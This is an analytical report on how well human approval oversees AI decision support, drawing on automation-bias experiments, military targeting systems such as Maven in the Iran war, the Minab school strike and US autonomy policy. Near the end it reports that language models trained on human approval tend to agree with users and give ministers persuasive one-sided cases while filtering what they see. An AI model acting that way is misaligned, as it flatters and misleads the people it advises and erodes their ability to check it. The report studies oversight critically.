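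In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed 54 Australian cadets short films in which a stranger produced an object such as a rifle or a camera, and asked them to shoot or hold fire. Labels on the screen imitated a recognition system and were correct, incorrect or absent. The labels had no significant effect on the cadets' decisions. The researchers then blurred the films, thinking that uncertain viewers might rely more on the labels, and repeated the experiment with 27 other cadets. The labels still made no significant difference, although an experiment that small could easily miss a moderate effect. The cadets remained very confident even when they were wrong.

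Doctors have underused language models in a similar way. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared physicians who could consult a model with others who used only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians scored 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

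These studies are good evidence against the common assumption that people will approve whatever a machine suggests. They are weaker evidence that human approval is a good safeguard, because a sceptical officer may still reject good recommendations and approve bad ones. For example, an officer who rejects a tenth of all recommendations at random stops only about a tenth of the bad ones.

### When the advice is usually right

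People would trust real systems more than the ones in the aircraft experiments, which gave wrong advice about half the time. An army would probably not keep a system that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A more accurate system might therefore make fewer mistakes, but its supervisors might catch a smaller share of them.

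The clearest demonstration comes from breast-cancer screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly, so even they missed more than half of the system's errors, which would put them between the first two rows of the table.

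Language models add fluent explanations to their advice. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, researchers gave 44 physicians six invented cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT. All were free to ignore its advice and had learned about its weaknesses in a 20-hour course on AI. For half of them, the researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70 per cent of the physicians consulted it, and those exposed to the errors did significantly worse. According to the medical newsletter AI-Rx, physicians scored 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 14 percentage points lower with flawed advice.

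*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved unaided. An officer who ignored all machine advice would avoid the errors caused by wrong advice but lose the benefit of correct advice.

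### Time pressure and the effort of checking

The evidence is mixed on whether hurried and overworked people accept more bad advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, notes that the effect of time pressure seems to vary with the task. Most research links automation bias to doing several tasks at once, but researchers have also found it in people doing only one.

The difficulty of checking a recommendation may matter more than the time available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort and when they already thought well of AI. Forty-five seconds may be plenty to compare a wing with a picture in a guide, but ten minutes may be far too short to check a recommendation based on thousands of intercepted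 messages that the officer has never read.

### Losing the skill to disagree

The mammogram experiment suggests why skill loss matters. In the earlier example, if a command's reviewers caught errors at the rate of very experienced radiologists, they would approve about 2.2 wrong recommendations an hour. If they retired and their replacements caught errors at the rate of inexperienced radiologists, that number would rise by nearly half, to 3.2, even though the software was no worse.

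In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem as one of the "ironies of automation". Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than people, then ask those people to judge when the machine is wrong. Judging the machine is often harder than doing the original task, and automation takes away the practice people need to do it well.

Direct measurements, such as the fraction experiment reported by Chin and colleagues, cover only short periods. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites recent work on office tasks in which people who had fluent AI help felt they understood a lot but learned the least. An officer who felt that way would have little reason to ask for more training.

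In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) apply the same worry to senior commanders. They argue that commanders learn to make sense of confused situations by repeatedly making decisions, and they propose that armies keep a way of working without AI. The argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on a theory of how commanders learn. Testing it would mean following officers for years and periodically taking the software away.

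### Approval as a way to excuse the system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that a weak human check can be worse than none, because it makes a bad system look acceptable. He examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and papers defending the use of particular algorithms. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, a rule an agency can satisfy by having someone sign off on each result. Others demanded "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

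Green cites evidence that police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, regularly overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. How often officials disagree with a machine is therefore a poor measure of whether they improve its decisions.

Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the people who oversee the system. When police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor detective work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. In an army, the people who chose the software and gave an officer 45 seconds per decision could likewise blame the officer for signing the approval.

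Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, think US military policy gives similar false reassurance. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action, and they reject the assumption that such software leaves human judgement intact. Officers may share that assumption. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted AI more when people kept some control over it. If that control is weak in practice, requiring it could increase trust without making the system safer.

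### Better ways to review

Green's own examples suggest that human review can sometimes work. Staff using a child-welfare algorithm in Pennsylvania overrode many of its errors. He also accepts that better procedures could help, although he doubts they could fix the problem completely.

One promising procedure is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Both aircraft experiments worked this way, which may partly explain why so few cadets followed wrong advice. An army that showed its officers the AI's answer first should expect worse results. But a preliminary judgement takes time. If it took two minutes, the officer could handle at most 30 recommendations an hour instead of 80.

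Explanations have a less consistent record. They made Israeli soldiers less averse to AI advice, but in several studies cited by Green they increased people's trust in wrong advice. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A targeting system that linked each claim to the original photograph would meet this condition better than one that wrote a persuasive paragraph. A photograph from a source the AI had not used would help even more, since a reviewer who sees only the machine's evidence may repeat its mistake.

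The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, so training helps less than its advocates hope. Teaching people to use a particular procedure may work better than general warnings. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when the models come with AI training or are part of a structured workflow. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat suggest that armies assign people to challenge the AI's recommendations and make commanders record their reasoning. Either measure would give officers practice in disagreeing, but would also require more staff and slow decisions.

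### From the laboratory to the command post

Many experiments on automation bias use people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real work, and all four studies that found no bias tested experts in this way. This is a good reason to expect officers to do better than the public, as the cadets did.

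A field trial in medicine is also somewhat reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who received a chatbot's assessment of their patients and the notes of doctors who didn't. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot, but the comparison doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

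Command differs from these settings in ways that could make review worse. A radiologist can usually re-examine a scan later, and nobody is trying to deceive the scanner. An officer may face an enemy who has studied the software, after months of good advice from it. Superiors may also want faster approvals. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed them would show no automation bias in the psychological sense, but would still approve the wrong recommendation.

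Most of these experiments also give the reviewer something to approve or reject. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which AI selects which options the commander sees. In its example, aircraft have only minutes of fuel left and the system highlights a single building. The commander might examine that building carefully and never learn that the software had filtered out a better choice.

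## What armed forces have delegated so far

Armed forces now use AI for every kind of step that the imaginary air-defence command took, from sorting tracks to firing without approval, but they have delegated some jobs much further than others. The public evidence is just as uneven. Some systems have been used in war, while others are known mainly from the claims of companies that sell them or from doctrine, which states what an armed force intends to do.

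| Function | What the software does | What people still do | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close defence against missiles and rockets | Detects, tracks and, in automatic mode, fires | Set limits, switch modes, stop the firing | Decades of use |
| Drones that finish an attack after losing their link | Keeps a target in view and steers into it | Choose the target before the link fails | Combat in Ukraine |
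| Target recommendation | Suggests and ranks targets, matches weapons to them | Approve each strike | Combat in Iran and Gaza |
| Planning agents and drone swarms | Drafts plans, coordinates vehicles | Not yet settled | Trials, budgets and doctrine |
| Nuclear early warning | Sorts sensor data | Judge the warning, decide whether to launch | Policy papers and indirect reports |

Whether any of this supports the argument about competitive delegation depends on whether officials cited a rival, whether human review shrank, whether people could take the function back, and whether anyone has done so.

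### Missile defence

In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) describes automated air defence as the closest precedent for AI in targeting. Such systems can complete an engagement without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that people set beforehand. Israel's Iron Dome, for example, predicts where each incoming rocket will land, so its crews can ignore those heading for open ground.

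States automated missile defense because missiles are fast, a reason that would have applied even if no rival had any AI. When the automatic mode is on, human review shrinks to seconds. But raids come in bursts, so crews can return to manual control between them with little risk, as they have done for decades. Switching back during a raid would be very dangerous.

### Drones that lose their link

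The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers by a radio video link, which the enemy can jam. The link is most likely to fail near the target, where the drone flies low and close to the jammers. Software can take over for this last stretch. Once the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, the drone tracks it by comparing successive camera images and flies into it, even with no signal.

In a March 2025 report on Ukraine, CSIS estimated that such guidance software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, a unit would need about seven drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it. These are battlefield estimates rather than results from a controlled trial.

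The pilot still chooses the target but cannot call off the attack after losing the link to the drone, for instance if a civilian car pulls up alongside the target. An artillery crew can't recall a shell either, so this loss of control isn't new. It is much greater if the drone looks for its own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could do this. The report was one side's assessment of its enemy's hardware, and it doesn't show how often Russian units use the drone that way.

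Here the pressure to delegate does come from a rival, but from its jammers rather than its AI. Soldiers could return to manual control at once, but they would miss more targets, so they have little reason to try while the jamming lasts. Both sides also keep the pilot in control by flying drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which radio signals can't jam. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, so it doesn't replace onboard guidance everywhere.

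Ukraine has also used AI further from the front. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Ukrainian forces used software from the American company Palantir during the liberation of Kherson to find Russian positions by combining commercial satellite images with secret intelligence, and people then ordered the strikes.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The best-documented system for recommending targets is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, also built by Palantir. It began in 2017 as a way to reduce the workload of intelligence analysts, who were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Engineers thought software could alert the analysts when something of interest appeared. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave this account to a House subcommittee in May 2026 (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

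Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the usual American planning process. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike. A specialist matches weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners turn the results into a war plan, and operations staff use it to write orders for individual units. Maven can now also suggest targets, match weapons to them and assess the damage afterwards, but Pentagon policy still requires a person to select each target.

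The United States used Maven heavily in Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, by the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Stanley told Congress in a single statement that targeting timelines had fallen "from days into seconds" and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said the tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can decide faster than the enemy can react. None of these figures measures how long an officer spends deciding whether to strike.

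Palantir's own claims go further. Its chief technology officer called the war the first large-scale combat operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). *Pentagon AI speeds warfare in Iran strikes, raising questions of accountability* (2026) reports another Palantir employee's claim that Maven had cut the number of intelligence officers needed for targeting analysis from 2,000 to 20, though the company has an obvious interest in claiming a large reduction.

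If the claim were true and covered the whole campaign, twenty officers on twelve-hour shifts would have had about 42 minutes for each target, at 340 targets a day, compared with about 70 hours for two thousand officers. Forty-two minutes may be enough to confirm that a radar is still where it was last week, but probably not to check the history of a building in a town. However, much of the checking should have happened before the war, because the United States compiles target lists years in advance.

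Reports differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did within Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One describes it as an add-on that coordinates other parts of the system and doesn't directly recommend targets. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. These accounts may describe the same work in different words. A model that summarises the documents behind a ranking can affect which buildings an officer sees first, even if another program produces the ranking.

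Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems do a similar job, combining satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage for targeting, according to the Belfer Center. *Humanity's Last Order* (Lacey, 2026) repeats a report that early in the Gaza war Lavender produced targets so fast that commanders had only 20 seconds for each, less than half the 45 seconds in the earlier example. The figure comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the magazine +972. The Israeli army has denied using AI to identify people as militants and describes its systems as tools for analysts.

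### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children. American officials told reporters that the United States was responsible. By late September the military had not formally accepted responsibility, although Cooper had testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

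The error began long before Maven could have played a part. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard but was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them. According to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times, the note was missed because the military's systems did not share data. The targeting database still listed the building as a military site.

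Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved strikes. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

AI's role in the strike is harder to establish. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former officials who blame the people who built and checked the target list. It argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. Officials told the New York Times much the same in March. In September, however, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed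 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the investigators listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, though the article's headline mentions only AI.

Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). As of October, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

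So people had left the error in the database and overridden the warnings. Maven appears to have passed the error on as a recommendation. It is unknown whether officers would have struck the site without that recommendation, or whether they checked it less carefully because it came from Maven. Defense One argues that Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate it. Speed can't be the whole explanation, since the analyst's note had been available for almost seven years. But the ability to strike hundreds of targets a day creates demand for that many targets, which gave commanders a reason to ignore a warning that would have shortened the list.

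Officials had also cut human review in ways that didn't require AI. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended a programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025 and lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for this work shrank from ten people to one and that the Pentagon was using AI instead.

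After the strike, Central Command restored some review. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report, describes stricter procedures for rechecking planned targets and dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the military's main databases. This is the closest the American record comes to a reversal, though part of it was an expansion of Maven's role. The changes may well prevent another Minab, but they also mean that an officer who doubts one of Maven's recommendations may use the same software to check it.

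### The dispute with Anthropic

While the war continued, the Pentagon wanted unrestricted access to Claude from Anthropic, one of its suppliers. Anthropic refused, citing concerns about mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from doing business with the government and its contractors, according to NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security*. Anthropic sued. By May, Klare reports, the Pentagon had recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role.

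The dispute provides rare evidence of how hard it is to remove an AI system that is already in use. Contractors warned that taking Claude out of classified work could take months and slow active operations, according to Particle News' *Pentagon's Battlefield AI Enters Legal Crossfire as Maven Drives Faster Targeting*. Contractors may exaggerate the difficulty, and Defense One notes that Maven had many of its functions before any language model was added. Even so, the Pentagon only had to replace one component with a competitor's product, and giving the same work back to people would presumably take longer.

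Both sides had a reasonable argument about control. A government that answers to voters has good reason not to let a contractor decide which lawful operations it may conduct. A developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and by refusing it can slow a step that officials are too hurried to examine. The Pentagon's response strengthened the state's control over its suppliers and removed one outside check on how much it delegates to their software.

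### The June order

On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, and it places accountability for AI within the military chain of command. The White House summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), adds that systems in the field must be "robust, steerable, controllable".

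The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* complains that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors used autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". This is the reasoning of the assurance game, in which a state that believes its rivals have abandoned restraint has reason to do the same, whether or not the belief is correct.

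The memorandum also criticises "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The government evidently understands that a system can become too hard to give up, at least when the dependence is on a company. Having several suppliers would let the Pentagon drop any one of them, but wouldn't help it do the work without AI.

### Directive 3000.09 and what it leaves out

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned that a hurried revision could shorten testing and weaken commanders' judgement over the use of force.

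The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons.

The review's restraining effect is hard to judge. The Pentagon once said that no weapon had been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had combined the potential to kill with enough autonomy to require review, or any that did had received a waiver. By early 2023 the Pentagon's statements had become more ambiguous. If no weapon has triggered the review, it may be discouraging risky proposals, or it may have no effect.

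The argument over definitions is about where a person's choice ends. A drone whose pilot marks a tank before the link fails is semi-autonomous, because the pilot selected the target. The 2012 version of the directive expressly prohibited such a drone from picking a new target after losing contact. If the tank drives into a garage and the drone attacks a truck instead, the drone has behaved as an autonomous weapon. A drone that would switch targets and one that wouldn't could have identical hardware and differ by a few lines of code. Maven falls outside both definitions because it isn't a weapon, though it may influence far more deaths than either drone.

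Anthropic's objection refers to "fully autonomous weapons", which is not one of the directive's categories. A company and a general could agree to ban such weapons and still disagree about whether the ban covers the drone that attacks the truck. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) thinks the definitions need only an update, but he describes the lack of agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon as a critical gap.

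Members of Congress have tried to close the gap. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to software that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about force, which would include Maven, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called it a "big change". He said that in conventional planning many people with different expertise check one another as they work, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan.

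The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the requirements in the Senate's draft, which concentrates on the systems themselves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses, and could not use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee approved the text on 10 June, five days after the President's order, but both chambers still had to pass it.

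The records would be valuable because they could show how often officers depart from a recommendation. The requirement for manual control is of little use without staff who can do the job by hand. The committee also wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The testing office that would enforce much of the framework faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

### From the September hearing to a new command

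On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-assisted targeting under control, because recommendations could arrive faster than people could authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Two weeks later, on 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026), it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, alongside those that run American operations in Europe or the Pacific. Both armed services committees had already included a command for autonomous systems in their draft bills.

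A Pentagon memo of 30 November set the timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. By 4 December, the project's leaders were to issue guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics. They were to confer with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and send the President a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise it, but the memo adds that the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass a law.

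The memo explains the command mainly in terms of money. The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and win "the cost exchange", meaning the enemy should have to spend more to destroy a weapon than the weapon cost. Stanley made the same point in May, calling it a losing equation to fire a multi-million-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone.

An unmanned force need not be autonomous, since the command could buy a million drones and give each one a pilot. But pilots would soon become the most expensive part of such a force, and the obvious way to save money is to have one person supervise many drones. The Pentagon is already testing this with Swarm Forge, a programme for semi-autonomous swarms. The new career fields might produce officers who understand the machines well enough to overrule them, but they would also create a group of people whose promotions depend on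 using more of them.

### What China has said and what it has built

Chinese leaders have made AI central to their military plans. In 2020 they officially affirmed "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and related technologies, as a goal in modernising the People's Liberation Army by 2035. Chinese law also requires companies to cooperate with the security services on request, which should make it easier to move civilian AI into military use.

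This is evidence of intent, but there is much less evidence of use. The Belfer Center's most specific example is a group at Xi'an Technological University that used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations, which researchers can do without any change in how generals command. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no Chinese equivalent of the Iran campaign in which to compare doctrine with practice. A planner in Washington who reads Chinese doctrine as a description of current forces will overestimate how much China has delegated, and Chinese officers could similarly overestimate American delegation if they believe Palantir's advertising.

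### Nuclear command and early warning

AI is already used around nuclear weapons, mostly in jobs far from the decision to launch. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) surveyed official documents and technical, media and industry reports, and found signs of AI in US nuclear maintenance, diagnostics, testing, planning and stockpile management. If an AI system misjudges when a bomber needs a new part, the error is a minor problem, and engineers can overrule the system.

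Early warning is more sensitive, because leaders might have only minutes to act on a warning. Saalman lists Chinese radars and early-warning platforms among the equipment thought to use AI for awareness and decision-making. China is also reportedly building a layered network of radars and satellites. AI could help sift the network's data, but this is partly an inference from what the technology can do. Some Chinese experts expect better detection to reduce misjudgements, while others worry that AI will weaken deterrence and speed up escalation.

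Official policy keeps people in charge. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because a president who personally decides to launch could be acting on a machine's false warning. The Senate's draft ban is narrower, covering the decision to launch but not the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate Senate bill would prohibit. The Trump administration has not published its own nuclear posture review, and China has gone back to speaking generally of human control over "relevant weapon systems".

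Russia discloses even less. In 2011 the commander of its missile forces said that Perimeter, the Soviet system for ensuring retaliation, still existed, but his statement does not show whether Russia has added modern AI to it.

There is no public evidence that any state has handed the decision to launch nuclear weapons to AI, or has reduced the number of people who must agree to a launch. Officials have good reason to be cautious, and they can remain so as long as their forces can survive a first strike. It would be harder to notice if the people who assess warnings gradually came to rely more on software.

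### How much rivalry explains

Officials often cite rivals, but this is weak evidence of their motives, because citing a rival also helps them argue for a larger budget. Stanley told Congress that the Chinese state had invested an estimated $150 billion to $300 billion in energy and computing for AI in recent decades, compared with tens of billions in coordinated US federal investment. His comparison left out American companies, although a few pages earlier he had put their spending on AI infrastructure at more than $400 billion in 2025 alone.

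The largest documented use of AI in targeting was also against a much weaker opponent. There is no public evidence that Iran had a system like Maven or that American commanders needed one to avoid defeat. They used it because it let them strike more targets with fewer people, which would be useful against almost any enemy. In terms of the earlier game, much of the benefit did not depend on what Iran had delegated. One could object that the Pentagon treats such wars as practice for a conflict with China. Stanley did present Epic Fury as proof of a method he wants to extend to three million users.

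Staff shortages and the volume of data explain Maven's origins better than rivalry does. Stanley recalled that in Iraq and Afghanistan, "scaling operations meant scaling people". Armed forces put guidance software in drones because of jamming, and much of the enthusiasm for unmanned forces comes from cost.

Accuracy is the most appealing motive but has the least support. The Belfer Center expects AI to reduce mistaken strikes, and software that compares satellite images might have saved the school in Minab. But Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians, which rose after its introduction. Maven didn't necessarily cause the rise, since the number and kind of strikes also affect civilian harm. Still, greater accuracy remains a hope and can't yet justify the delegation.

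Rivalry seems to most affect how fast armed forces delegate and how much oversight they keep. The June order cited competitors' behaviour to justify removing restrictions. Lacey, writing for a military audience, predicts that if AI becomes much more capable than it is today, any armed force that keeps people in or on the loop will lose. But a general who accepts this prediction will start cutting human review well before AI becomes that capable.

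The attempts to make Maven permanent may matter as much as any single decision to use it. The Pentagon is turning it into a programme of record, which gives it a secure place in the budget for many years. Maven has more than 50,000 users, and Stanley wants to build other command systems around it. The United States could still plan an air campaign without Maven, because many officers learned to do so before it existed, but that will be less true in ten years.

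### What secrecy hides

To judge whether officers still exercise effective control, an outsider would need to know how many recommendations each reviewer received and rejected, how long the reviews took, and how many of the rejections were correct. Most of this information is secret, and none of it is available for the 13,000 targets in Iran. The Pentagon has also been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons Directive 3000.09 has affected, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

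Secrecy can also keep lessons from the people who need them. Cohen reports that after Minab, Central Command "locked down" what investigators had learned from interviews, and only a handful of officers could read it while others were still launching strikes. By early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such an incident. One US official said an independent investigation was meant to replace the review. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked whether AI had played a part, Central Command declined to comment because the inquiry was under way.

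Armed forces have legitimate reasons to hide how their systems choose targets, since an enemy could use the details to deceive them. But the same secrecy prevents rivals from learning how much human review each has kept. The June order's statement that competitors show little regard for human oversight may be correct, but Saalman surveyed Chinese documents and could not even establish at which stage of a nuclear decision China's promise of human control would apply.

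## What governments have delegated in administration and the economy

Outsiders can learn far more about automated decisions in a tax office than in an army. The people affected receive a letter, and some of them appeal, sue or call a journalist. Courts and parliaments publish what they find. Civil government is therefore the best place to check whether a state has ever lost control of a decision by automating it, and whether competition with foreign rivals played a part.

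### How economic rivalry could reach a ministry

Suppose two countries want the same battery factory. One takes two years to approve the plans, while the other uses software to check applications and takes six months. If the company picks the faster country, ministers in the slower one have a reason to buy similar software. Writing rules for new industries faster and forecasting the economy better could also attract investors. Cheaper tax collection frees money directly. A state that collects 300 billion a year and spends 1 per cent of it on collection would save 1.5 billion a year by halving that cost, and could spend the money on missiles.

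In *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, McBride (2025) argues that a capable bureaucracy is an asset in the AI race. Most writing on the race is about computing power, energy, talent and capital, and he thinks it neglects the officials who must put these resources to use. A government that wants to double its electricity supply, for example, needs people who can plan and carry out the work. He also expects defence to depend increasingly on governments making better decisions faster. A state that rebuilds its administration around AI can also export the result, as China has done with smart-city technology and India with open-source software for public services.

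McBride gives no example of a country that fell behind because its ministries were slow to adopt AI, and his own comparison fits poorly with the claim that this happens. In his account, the United States leads in AI without a clear vision for its bureaucracy, while the European Union is rapidly losing competitiveness despite having some of the world's best digital governments. Good administration may well help a country compete, but so far it hasn't determined which countries lead.

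Economic pressure also works more slowly than the pressure on an air-defence command. A country that is slow to issue permits loses factories over years, so it has time to see whether a neighbour's software fails before buying its own.

Tom Davidson, who studies advanced AI at the research organisation Forethought, told Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that governments may soon have too little time to make decisions as they do now. If AI made technology and political crises move ten times faster, he said, a decision that now takes a government a day would in effect take ten days. He would rather build AI into democratic institutions than give one leader the power to act quickly. For example, Britain and Germany could each explain their constraints to AI systems, which would negotiate an arms agreement within a day and leave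 the final decision to human leaders.

### The emperor's secretaries

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses Chinese history to explain how a ruler can keep the right to make the final decision but lose the capacity to govern. An emperor could not read every report from a huge territory, so he relied on others to read them for him. Those people could run much of the state without challenging his authority. Niu describes three ways they did this and finds a counterpart to each in modern AI.

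Language models that developers train on human approval tend to agree with their users, so a minister who hints at a favourite policy may get a well-written case for it and little about its flaws. Niu compares this training with an episode under the Qin dynasty, when the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, and he later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. After that, officials were too frightened to contradict him, and the emperor could no longer learn the truth from his own court.

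The Tang civil service was thorough but slow, so emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first. If a report of famine reached him only after he had approved a campaign, he could not have weighed the famine in his decision. Similarly, many AI systems now search an archive and pass on only the few documents that score as most relevant, so the official who reads the answer never sees the rest.

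The founder of the Ming dynasty abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to keep all power for himself, which left him with more paperwork than one man could handle. Secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document. If the emperor rejected a draft, he had to work out another answer himself, so he usually approved it. The leaders Davidson describes would be in the same position, with a finished treaty in front of them and no practical way to reconstruct the thousands of alternatives the AI systems had discarded.

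All of this can happen even if the adviser is loyal. Niu adds that fear of blame encourages officials to approve what the software recommends. An official who overrules the software and is wrong is solely responsible, whereas one who followed it can blame the software.

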